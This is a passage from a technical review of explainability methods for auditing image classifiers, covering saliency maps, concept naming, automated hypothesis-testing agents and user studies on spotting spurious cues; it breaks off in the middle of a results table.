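On X-rays without a tag, three of the four saliency methods produced only weakly similar maps for the defective and sound classifiers, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. The defect may therefore have left some trace in the maps, but an auditor with a single classifier has no sound one to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may still reveal unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

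Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
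|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people more doubtful about the defective classifier, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's scores rejected it. This is good evidence that TCAV is useful for validation, but not that it helps with exploration, because somebody first has to include the cue among the concepts.

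### Eighteen people debug a bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who develop machine-learning models, then built a tool that lets users either test a hypothesis or search without one. Such a tool can show which approach people choose. In the interviews, they showed each person an invented scene classifier and asked how to decide whether it was ready for use. The interviewees often reasoned in concepts, including combinations and absences, such as "green cactus" or "NOT cactus". Most formed a hypothesis from a few images and did not test it. None used the automatic debugging methods from the research literature.

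The tool displayed the classifier's errors in a table of true and predicted classes, with saliency maps for each cell. It also included SECA's statistics, a page where users could query any combination of concepts, and a page of expert knowledge about birds. The researchers then trained a classifier for ten species and planted several faults:

| | Visible in wrong predictions | Hidden behind correct predictions |
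|---|---|---|
| Incomplete feature | Pine grosbeak recognised by red, although females are yellow | Monk parakeet recognised by green alone |
| Irrelevant feature | Gila woodpecker recognised by a cactus, which some test images lack | Hooded merganser recognised by water, which is also in the test images |

Eighteen people took part in one-hour sessions, thinking aloud as they worked. Six had developed at most one image model, five had less than four years of experience, and seven had more. Participants earned one point for finding a fault if they also proposed a suitable correction, and half a point otherwise.

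Two thirds of the participants found faults. The average score was 3.5 points, and some experienced participants found up to seven faults. But the study had no comparison group without explanations. After letting the participants explore freely, the researchers also discussed four failures with them, so the scores do not measure unaided searching.

The hidden faults were the hardest to find. Participants started from the classifier's wrong predictions and did not think to look for faults behind correct ones unless the researchers prompted them. Some came across a hidden fault by chance while investigating an error. Others noticed "water" or "branch" in SECA's list for the whole dataset and wondered why a bird classifier would need them. Their observations are the study's best evidence for global explanations, because people who look only at errors can't find a fault that hasn't caused any.

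Local explanations were better for rare errors. For example, one American goldfinch looked reddish because of the photograph's brightness, and the classifier classified it as a pine grosbeak. Participants could see this in the image but not in the statistics.

All participants browsed the displayed explanations, but only half used queries. Those who wrote queries used them for validation, such as checking whether a feature occurred only in certain errors. Some compared two queries that differed by a single concept, which informally tests what that concept adds. Three participants said queries work best for people who already know the typical problems. One of them works with X-rays and would have liked to search directly for background objects, such as pacemaker parts.

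Having both modes did not prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that supports an existing belief. One participant concluded from a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species. Looking at other species seemed to confirm this, so the participant did not work out which colours caused problems or search for other faults. Others formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images and proposed a correction without testing it. Some also assumed that whatever the map highlighted on a correctly classified bird must be a sensible feature, a mistake that lets faults go unnoticed.

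Participants with more experience generally found more faults. Those without experience who found fewer than two did not know where to begin. Three of the seven most experienced participants also found fewer than two, because they did not want to look for faults in the features the classifier used. Experienced participants mostly kept to the saliency maps they knew, while the less experienced switched more freely between maps and statistics. Few people in any group questioned the explanations. Two asked how the tool computed the maps, and four doubted whether the global explanations were faithful. The researchers recommend more guidance and warnings about common misreadings, but are wary of full automation because users could come to trust the debugging tool without understanding it.

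### From changed images to a tested hypothesis

A program can also search for hypotheses and then test each one by editing images. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, divide this process into five stages:

1. For each of many images, a generator makes a counterfactual, a version with small changes that alter the classifier's answer.
2. A vision-language model describes the differences in words, such as "the red thing became purple".
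3. A language model reads all the descriptions and suggests general rules, such as "class 1 contains a red object".
4. The program tests each rule, first by measuring its association with the predictions and then by editing images.
5. The program or the user combines the most promising concepts and tests the combinations in the same way.

The search starts from changes that affected this classifier, rather than from a list of common problems. The language model does not need the class names.

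For the first part of the test, another model checks whether each image contains the concept c, and the program calculates how closely this matches the prediction y:

DI = I(c; y) / H(c)

H(c) is the uncertainty about whether an image contains the concept, and I(c; y) is how much knowing the prediction reduces that uncertainty. DI is 0 if the concept and the prediction are unrelated, and 1 if the prediction is enough to tell whether the concept is present. This step takes little computation and removes most candidates.

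For the rest, the program adds the concept to images without it and removes it from images with it. It then calculates the causal concept effect, ignoring the sign. Suppose that adding a red object changes the answer from 0 to 1 for 30 of 100 images, and removing red objects changes it from 1 to 0 for 60 of another 100. If no answer changes in the other direction, the effect is 90/200, or 45 percent.

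Zablocki and colleagues first tried GIFT on 12 classifiers trained to detect simple objects in artificial scenes. In 11 cases, the true rule ranked first after the fourth stage. In the other, the rule was "red metal object", but the language model suggested only "red object" (an effect of 43 percent) and "metal object" (12 percent). Combining them gave the true rule, with an effect of 62 percent. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of differences with separate captions for the two images, GIFT found only 4 of the 12 rules.

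The size of the effect is harder to interpret than the ranking. For one classifier, "metal object" had an effect of only 24 percent, although it was the only thing the classifier had learned to detect. The editing model probably failed to make many of the changes cleanly.

The second test used a classifier that judges whether faces are old or young. Adding or removing glasses had an effect of 10.5 percent, and doing the same with forehead wrinkles had an effect of 8.5 percent. Changing both had an effect of 24.1 percent, about five points more than their sum, but with 200 images a difference of that size could be due to chance. Changing grey hair and wrinkles around the eyes together had an effect of 7.8 percent, less than changing those wrinkles alone. These results show that changing several features at once can alter more answers than changing one, but they are weak evidence that the classifier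 depends on the features in combination.

In the third test, the classifier had learned from biased data that a car cannot turn right if there are vehicles on the left. GIFT proposed 13 concepts, and three of them had strong effects: dense traffic (51 percent), dense traffic in the left lane (45 percent) and dense traffic close to the car (27 percent). A language model that had to guess possible biases without seeing any counterfactuals missed the problem. In an earlier study, 35 percent of people who looked at the counterfactuals also missed it. This is good evidence that GIFT is useful for exploration, though an auditor still has to recognise that dense traffic in the left lane is the suspicious concept.

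GIFT could miss the rule for the coloured stamps, because it would probably discard both yellow and the time before the fifth stage. It would find the rule only if the language model suggested the combination directly. Zablocki and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 that still tests every proposed explanation on edited images.

### Agents that revise their hypotheses

GIFT proposes its hypotheses once, while newer programs use the results of each test to form the next hypothesis. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a language model with tools to run a classifier and to find, generate and edit images. SAIA experiments until it reaches a conclusion, such as "the classifier recognises teddy bears in educational settings". A separate language model then describes new images with and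 without the supposed cue, and an image generator produces them. If the classifier's scores don't differ as expected, SAIA looks for the reason and starts again. In the teddy bear example, it found that the highest scores went to images of children playing with the bear, whatever the setting. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known dependencies. Each one combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is missing. A language model compared the agents' conclusions with the true dependency and preferred SAIA's in about 60 percent of cases where the dependency was strong. SAIA also examined existing models and found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them.

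Ten more models depended on two attributes. Five required both together, such as a wooden bench and a beach setting, and SAIA found both attributes in four of these models. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An agent without the revision step found both in none of the ten. Five models of each kind are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that after confirming one cue, the agent should remove it and continue searching.

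Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's expectations can limit what the agent considers and lead to confirmation bias, much as in the human debugging sessions. SAIA did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men, than on stereotypical ones. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models, so an agent using a current model might do better.

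Two other approaches change where the hypotheses come from or how a program checks them. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images that strongly activate a class and has a language model explain them, so the auditor needs no training photographs. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) starts with candidate phrases and uses the classifier's own activations to measure how much each phrase influences a prediction. This is quicker than editing images, but it explains individual predictions.

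Tests on edited images also need a control for false alarms. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that redrawing an image with an image generator is enough to change the margin between the class scores. It therefore compares the effect of each edit with the change the same editor causes when there is no real effect. In the ambulance example, the auditor could have the editor redraw the blue sky as another blue sky, and count only the additional change caused by a grey one. The paper also notes that filling in part of an image cannot be used to test hypotheses about lighting or weather. To find out whether the classifier fails in the rain, the auditor would have to change the whole scene, including the road surface and the light, or collect photographs taken on rainy days.

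## Naming concepts and limiting their number

Programs that search for concepts often return groups of image patches without names. Suppose one group contains patches of grey water, a grey fin and a grey belly, all important for the class "shark". An auditor could call the group "shark", "sea" or "grey", and each name leads to a different decision about the classifier. A classifier that recognises sharks by their bodies works as intended. One that relies on the sea will fail on a shark lying on the deck of a boat, and one that relies on grey may mistake a seal for a shark.

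SECA avoids this problem by having people choose the words, but this takes many hours of work. Several newer methods have a model choose them instead.

### Matching neurons to a word list

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, proposed a way to name a network's neurons. A neuron here means a channel, the set of activations in a layer that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. The auditor supplies the network, a collection of images without labels and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. The method has three steps:

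1. The vision-language model CLIP scores how well each word fits each image.
2. The program runs the same images through the classifier and records the neuron's average activation on each one.
3. The program chooses the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations.

The third step concentrates on B, the images that activate the neuron most:

score(word) = log P(word | B) − λ log P(word)

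P(word | B) is the product of the probabilities that CLIP gives the word for each image in B. P(word) is the average of such products over all neurons in the layer, so subtracting it penalises words that fit many neurons. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. An invented example with three words:

| Image | "Grey" | "Shark" | "Sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey fin | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Grey belly | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
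| Grey water | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

"Grey" has the highest product because it fits all three images. But if the average product over the layer is 0.016 for "grey" and 0.004 for "shark", and λ is 1, then "grey" fits this neuron 4 times as well as average and "shark" about 6 times. The program would choose "shark", even if the neuron responds only to the colour.

Oikarinen and Weng checked the names on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for one class and the class name is the correct answer. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, the method named 95 percent of the neurons correctly. It labeled five layers of the network in under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection, an older method that needs images in which people have outlined every object.

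Neurons in the inner layers have no correct name to compare with, so crowd workers looked at the ten images that activated a neuron most and rated how well the name described them on a scale from 1 to 5. The names scored 3.57 on average, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words. These ratings may overstate how well the method works, because the names usually fitted the top 0.1 percent of images, but images in the top 1 or 5 percent often showed something only loosely related.

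Some of the errors would mislead an auditor. The method gave the name "zebra" to a neuron that probably detected stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detected blue. It also missed a third neuron's response to white backgrounds. If it named a neuron that detects blue sky "aeroplane", the auditor of the ambulance classifier might dismiss the neuron as a curiosity.

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) point out in *CE-FAM* that one concept can match several neurons, and that the best match varies from image to image. They tested whether the matched neurons' activation maps marked the right part of the image. For one network, the average hit rate was 20 percent for CLIP-Dissect and 25 percent for their own method, which combines many maps for each concept.

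An auditor can reject weak names or test them. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) keeps only names whose match with the neuron exceeds a threshold. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a test in which an image generator draws pictures of each candidate name and the program measures the neuron's average response, a:

score(name) = (a(name) − lowest a) / (highest a − lowest a)

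Suppose a neuron's average response is 9 to pictures of stripes, 7 to pictures of zebras and 1 to pictures generated for the least suitable name. "Stripes" then scores 1 and "zebra" scores 0.75, which corrects the mistake. This works only if the generator draws stripes on things other than zebras.

Other methods could help with the grey patches. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting images to the naming step, for example a grey fin next to a brown one. *DisParQ* (2026) represents each concept as a fixed part plus an attribute that varies between images, so "fin" and "grey" could have separate descriptions.

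### Describing the marked areas

A vision-language model can also do the crowd workers' job. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, start with a saliency map that gives each pixel an importance v between 0 and 1. They turn it into a mask:

M = 1 / (1 + exp(α(β − v)))

Multiplying the photograph by M blacks out the unimportant areas. With α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with an importance of 0.5 keeps 92 percent of its brightness and one with an importance of 0.3 keeps 8 percent. The vision-language model receives the masked photograph and the classifier's answer. It describes what is visible, explains whether this supports the answer, and gives a score from 0 to 5.

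To summarise a dataset, the program sorts the images into four groups:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | Correct | Misunderstood object |
| Classifier wrong | Attends to wrong object | Lack of understanding |

The researchers read the texts for 200 images and accepted 86 percent of those by GPT-4o-mini and 79 percent of those by Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they instead laid a coloured map over the photograph, as SECA does, the acceptance rates fell to 76 and 54 percent, probably because the colours hid details. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.54 with the researchers' own, compared with 0.71 between researchers. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

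Nguyen and colleagues also trained 31 classifiers on cats and dogs, some of them on data where every cat picture had a red dot in the corner. The share of images with a wrong answer or a low score was higher for the classifiers trained with the dot, with a correlation of 0.70. An auditor can therefore use the summary to tell that something is wrong, but has to read the individual descriptions or merge them into a list of concepts to find out that it is the dot.

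The model also receives the classifier's answer, which SECA's annotators do not see. Given a patch of orange and the label "ambulance", it may write "emergency stripe" where an annotator without the label would write "orange cloth". An auditor could avoid this by asking for the description first and revealing the label only when asking for the score.

### Reports based on generated images

DEXTER, the method from Carnemolla and colleagues that needs no photographs, obtains its words by experimenting on the classifier:

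1. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ...". A set of adjustable numbers in front of the sentence influences its choice of words.
2. An image generator draws the sentence.
3. The classifier scores the image, and the program adjusts the numbers so that the next words will raise the score of the chosen class.
4. After many rounds, the program generates 50 images of the class. A vision-language model writes a caption for each, then turns the captions into a report.

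One DEXTER search for the class "patio" began with unrelated words such as "head" and "book" and moved through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio". The search takes about ten minutes per class. For "dog sled", none of the five features that mattered most to the classifier included a sled. DEXTER can generate cues that an auditor might miss when working only from a fixed collection of photographs that lacks them.

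In a user study, 100 crowd workers rated reports on classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. The researchers had trained some of these classifiers on data with too many men in one group and too many women in the other. The reports scored 4.01 out of 5 on average for identifying whether a classifier had gender bias. But the workers already knew about the training data and never tested the classifiers, so they could judge only whether the reports matched their expectations.

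In another test, the researchers generated images for 30 ImageNet classes, 100 from the class name alone and 100 from the class name plus cues from the report. The classifier recognised the class in 65 percent of the first set and 81 percent of the second. The cues raised the rate for 20 classes, made no difference for 7 that were already at 100 percent, and lowered it for 3. The largest drop was for "rifle", where cues such as people in dark clothing lowered the rate from 85 to 68 percent. Carnemolla and colleagues regard this as the only sign of an invented cue.

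These results are better evidence than the ratings, but a longer prompt may simply help the generator draw the right object. For "space bar", the key on a keyboard, adding grid layouts and framed artworks to the prompt raised the rate from 6 to 57 percent, perhaps because a grid looks more like a keyboard. Adding a cue to an existing image without changing the rest, as GIFT does, would better separate the effect of the cue from the effect of drawing the object correctly.

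Each method saves labour but introduces its own kind of error:

| Source of the names | Gain over crowd annotation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Thousands of neurons in minutes | Confuses a property with objects that have it |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A description of every image at little cost | The label influences the description |
| DEXTER | Cues that the available photographs lack | The generator's habits shape the images |

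Crowd workers make mistakes too, but several of them can describe the same area independently, and the auditor can tell from their disagreement that the name is uncertain. A single model usually gives one confident answer, so the auditor usually can't detect uncertainty this way.

### When a model explains its own answers

An alternative that may be simpler is to ask a multimodal model to classify the photographs and explain its answers. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, giving them one or five labelled examples of each class. They asked for the label alone, then for increasingly formal explanations: ordinary prose, a list of features, if-then rules, and statements in a formal logic.

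Average accuracy fell from 93.8 percent without an explanation to 90.1 percent with formal logic. Most of the drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, whose accuracy fell from 95.1 to 83.0 percent. The other three together lost less than one percentage point, so explaining does not always make a model much worse.

The quality of the texts matters more to an auditor. A separate language model rated them from 1 to 5. The prose explanations scored 4.95 for readability and 4.84 for logical coherence, but only 3.69 for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the others. Some models gave the right label with a wrong explanation, for example naming a flower correctly but miscounting its petals.

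Even a perfect score would not have shown that an explanation was faithful, because the judge compared each text with the picture, not with the computation that produced the answer. A text can therefore be fluent and accurate about the picture but false about the model. The problem is greater for the ambulance classifier, which cannot write, so another model has to write the text, and that model has learned what ambulances look like. The text is evidence about the classifier only if the classifier's activations or responses to changed images determined what the text mentions.

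### How the probe dataset changes the explanation

The names also depend on the images used to probe the classifier. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier twice, once with each of two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). People had labelled objects and parts in both datasets.

They first fitted a simple formula that predicts the classifier's answer from a weighted sum of the labelled concepts, with a penalty that favours short lists. These were the concepts with the largest weights:

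| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Network Dissection was just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names with the two datasets, including one neuron labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. TCAV vectors trained for 32 concepts on each dataset detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

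Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. This is useful for finding out what the classifier has learned, but an auditor also needs images from where the classifier will be used, including some taken in the rain.

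### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "it is a bedroom because there is a bed" suggests that the classifier first detects the bed and then infers the room. If beds are harder to detect than bedrooms, the classifier probably recognises bedrooms in some other way.

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each concept from the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, and can be compared between rare and common concepts. The median was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the figures were 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent for species.

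In explanations of ten scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts for each scene was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3 percent, all five were harder: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

The comparison somewhat favours the scene classifier, because all its layers were trained to recognise scenes, while each concept detector was a linear model on top of a network trained for another purpose. A classifier may also use part of a concept, such as white porcelain, without being able to detect every toilet. The result is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but doesn't prove it wrong. An auditor who reads that the ambulance classifier relies on a small cross should check whether the cross can be detected from the classifier's activations.

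### The limit of 32 concepts

One explanation for "bedroom" listed 37 concepts with weights, from bed (+4.2) and coffee table (−1.5) to flower (−0.1). To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 crowd workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each worker looked at ten photographs and guessed which of four scenes the classifier would predict for each. Three groups had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they saw in the photograph, and the program added up the weights for each scene. A fourth group saw ten example images of each scene instead.

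| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of present concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene with the highest total was the classifier's answer. If participants had ticked the concepts perfectly, this figure would have been 100 percent, because the researchers chose only photographs for which the explanation worked. The concepts were barely more useful than example images and took longer to use.

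The workers then chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how many of the classifier's predictions each one explained correctly. Of the workers, 28 percent preferred 8 concepts, 33 percent preferred 16 and 21 percent preferred 32. Only 6 percent chose 64. The researchers conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts.

The evidence for a cut-off at exactly 32 is weak. Nobody tried to recognise 64 concepts, and predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8. The limit is based mainly on what people preferred, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults might accept a longer list. The evidence that shorter lists are easier to use is much stronger, since workers with 8 concepts were faster and overlooked fewer concepts.

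### What the limit means for combinations

Combinations use up the reader's attention much faster than single concepts. Eight concepts form 28 pairs, and 32 concepts form 496. If the explanation also distinguishes presence from absence, each pair has four versions, making 1,984 for 32 concepts. Even without distinguishing presence from absence, a 32-line explanation can list every concept and every pair for at most seven concepts.

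Applying a combination is also harder. If a reader recognises each of eight concepts 71.7 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the reader will recognise both concepts in a pair only 51 percent of the time, and all three in a triple 37 percent of the time. With 32 concepts to look for, the reader will recognise both concepts in a pair only 32 percent of the time. A reader who misses one concept in a weighted sum can sometimes still identify the right class from the others, but a reader who overlooks the light in an image that has both concepts will judge "stripe AND light" to be false.

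These figures are estimates, because Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only weighted sums, but the figures suggest keeping the concepts used in the search separate from the list shown to the reader. The program can examine hundreds of concepts and thousands of pairs, then show a few short rules, leaving out any pair that explains no more than its two concepts do separately. For the pedestrian photographs with coloured stamps, one rule with two concepts would be enough.

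### An interface that opens step by step

A long list of concepts is easier to use if the reader does not see all of it at once. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface for non-experts in deep learning that uses ACE to find concepts and TCAV to score them. This produced 1,211 concepts for 143 ImageNet classes, too many to read in order.

The program sorts similar concepts into clusters and displays them as a map of hexagonal tiles. Clicking on a cluster opens a chart of its concepts, ranked by influence, and clicking on a concept shows its image patches. The user can name the cluster by typing a note. The user can also filter the display with a histogram of accuracy to show only classes that the network often gets wrong.

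When the user selects several classes, each gets a card with a dot for every concept, and lines connect concepts from the same cluster. Opening a card shows the class's concepts in order of influence, with five example patches for each. Next to them, a grid shows how much each concept influenced the network's output on individual images.

Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with seven kinds of vehicle, including ambulances and police vans. The shared concepts included windows, the sides of cars, wheels and urban backgrounds. The urban background was not influential for jeeps, which mostly appeared in deserts or woods. When the network mistook a police van for an ambulance, the interface showed slightly higher influence scores for the ambulance concepts.

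Ten people tried the interface for about an hour and a half each. None was an expert in deep learning, but nine were graduate students in computer science, so the results may not apply to people outside that field. They completed three tasks, including finding what two similar classes have in common, and then explored freely. Most rated the interface easy to understand, use and learn. Some discovered without prompting that many pictures labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers.

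Participants also got stuck on some concepts that had no recognisable theme. Four had trouble matching concepts to the areas marked in an image. Three found some results puzzling, and one asked why the letters "police" counted against "police van". The study had no comparison group and did not measure how often participants' conclusions about the network were correct, so it is stronger evidence for the layout than for the explanations.

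The clusters have only numbers until the user names them, so automatic names would help. The example patches should stay beside the names so that a user who sees "zebra" next to a striped shirt can correct the name. Coarse names could also expand into finer ones, so that clicking "background" shows "sky", "road" and "houses".

ConceptExplainer does not show the combined effect of concepts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, white fur and a snowy background both raise the score for white wolf. They suggest, as a next step, showing whether the two together raise it more than either does alone.

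## What people conclude from concept explanations

Most people who tried ConceptExplainer found it easy to use, but nobody measured whether they came to understand the network correctly. Studies can measure whether people like an explanation, predict the classifier's output better with it, or use it to find a fault. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose the ambulance classifier relies only on blue sky. An experimenter has 100 test photographs: 45 ambulances and 5 vans under a blue sky, and 5 ambulances and 45 vans under a grey one. Every ambulance has a cross on it and no van does. Three groups of people each receive a different explanation:

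| Explanation | Do people like it? | Correct predictions | Do they find the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It looks for a cross" | Probably | 90 of 100 | No |
| "It looks for blue sky" | Probably not | 100 of 100 | Yes |
| "It looks at the background" | Probably not | About 50 of 100, if they guess | Yes, but not which part of the background |

The first explanation is false, but it would do well in most tests of liking and prediction.

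### Rating a classifier of railway danger

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, measured something close to liking. Thirty-three people from a university participant pool rated an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI was simulated, so Müller could choose both its decisions and its explanations. Each explanation consisted of five snippets from other photographs, which supposedly showed what the AI had seen. For a person walking on the tracks, the snippets could be of five types:

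| Type of concept | What the five snippets show | Average rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, for example | 31.9 |

Müller had expected the generalisation to be rated as highly as the precise concept, because an AI that recognises danger whatever the person is doing should work better in new situations. Instead, participants rated it about the same as the wrong action. They cared where the person was, but did not rate the AI higher for ignoring a less important detail.

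The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. When they agreed that a situation was dangerous, they gave the AI 44.3 points even if the snippets were irrelevant. When they disagreed with that decision, they gave it only 40.7 points for precise snippets. A low rating can therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that the answer is wrong.

One could object that a person's action does affect how dangerous a situation is, so participants had some reason to want the AI to get it right. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore added a clearly irrelevant feature, the background. They again recruited from a university participant pool, with 59 people aged 19 to 61, and simulated the AI.

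Participants saw a photograph of a trespasser and the AI's decision, and said whether they agreed. They then saw five whole scenes that had supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated how well it had done its job. Four features could match the original photograph: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, their action and the background. Each feature matched either in all five scenes or in only two or three. Müller and Klausing used all 16 combinations, and each participant rated 128 explanations.

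If the AI relies on a feature, that feature should stay the same across the scenes. If the AI ignores it, it should vary. A good AI would therefore produce scenes with the same distance, direction and action but different backgrounds. These are the average ratings:

| Feature | Same in all scenes | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
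| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants clearly preferred the AI to keep the three relevant features. The difference between their ratings of same and varied backgrounds was not statistically significant. Forty participants rated the two within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred it to vary, so the result was not due to opposite preferences cancelling out.

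In some combinations, participants even gave higher ratings when there were signs of the fault. When distance and direction varied but the action stayed the same, they gave higher ratings if the background also stayed the same. An AI that recognises the place and overlooks how close the person is to the tracks would be expected to produce this pattern. When all three relevant features stayed the same, the background made no difference to the ratings.

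Müller and Klausing suggest that participants asked which features matter for danger, and ignored the rest, because this was easier than asking what the AI relied on. Participants may also have wanted at least something in the scenes to match. A lack of warning can't fully explain the result, because the instruction video included a warning that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images. But the video used a dog as its example, and participants may not have applied the warning to railway scenes.

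### Patches and whole scenes

In earlier studies where explanations helped people detect a bias, the cue often fit in a small patch, such as a watermark, which a method can cut out and show alone. Distance from the tracks can't be isolated this way, because the picture has to include the person, the tracks and the space between them. The picture therefore also shows the background, whether or not the AI used it.

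The same applies to ambulances. If a method shows five patches of blue, the auditor will probably think of the sky at once. If it shows five whole photographs of ambulances, the auditor has to compare the stripes, the lights, the camera angle, the road and the sky before noticing that the sky is always blue, and then decide whether that is a coincidence. If 80 percent of the ambulance photographs have a blue sky, five chosen at random will all have one 33 percent of the time. With ten photographs, this drops to 11 percent, so showing more examples would help the auditor decide.

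Finally, the auditor has to recognise that the repetition is a problem. In the experiment, the same background reappeared in every scene, which should have been easy to see. Müller and Klausing point out that real cases would be subtler, for example if all the scenes came from the countryside or from sunny days.

### What a rating can show

The ratings are good evidence of what participants preferred but weak evidence of what they noticed. Someone who saw the repeated background and thought it harmless would give the same rating as someone who didn't notice it. To find out whether participants noticed the background, an experimenter would have to ask them which features the AI relied on, or whether it would still work at another station. A developer who used ratings like these to choose between classifiers would get no warning about the background.

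Noticing a problem doesn't always lead people to reject a classifier either. Before the study with hospital tags, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*). One classifier had learned to rely on the background. Most participants said its saliency maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some still recommended it for sale. The median willingness to recommend it was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the type of map. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

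### Which features does the network use?

A more direct test is to ask people what a network relies on and compare their answers with the truth. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, using pictures of two invented animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. When the legs were ambiguous, colour provided a further clue, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks was also related to the class, but gave no extra information in the ambiguous cases.

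Because a program generated the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see whether the network's answer changed. Changing the legs altered the answer in 41.7 percent of cases, the colour in 7.1 percent and the blocks' shape in 3.9 percent. Changing the background altered 2.6 percent of the answers, but in no consistent direction. The correct conclusion was that legs, colour and shape mattered, while background and posture did not.

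The researchers recruited 240 crowd workers with academic degrees and kept the answers of 192 after removing those who had copied text or seriously misunderstood the task. Each person saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by how strongly the network favoured one animal over the other. It contained no explanation.
- The counterfactual display showed how a picture would have to change for the network to change its answer.
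- The concept display showed five concepts found by matrix factorisation, the technique CRAFT also builds on. Each concept had example pictures with highlighted regions but no name.

Participants then marked each attribute as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would give 50 percent. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Attribute | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
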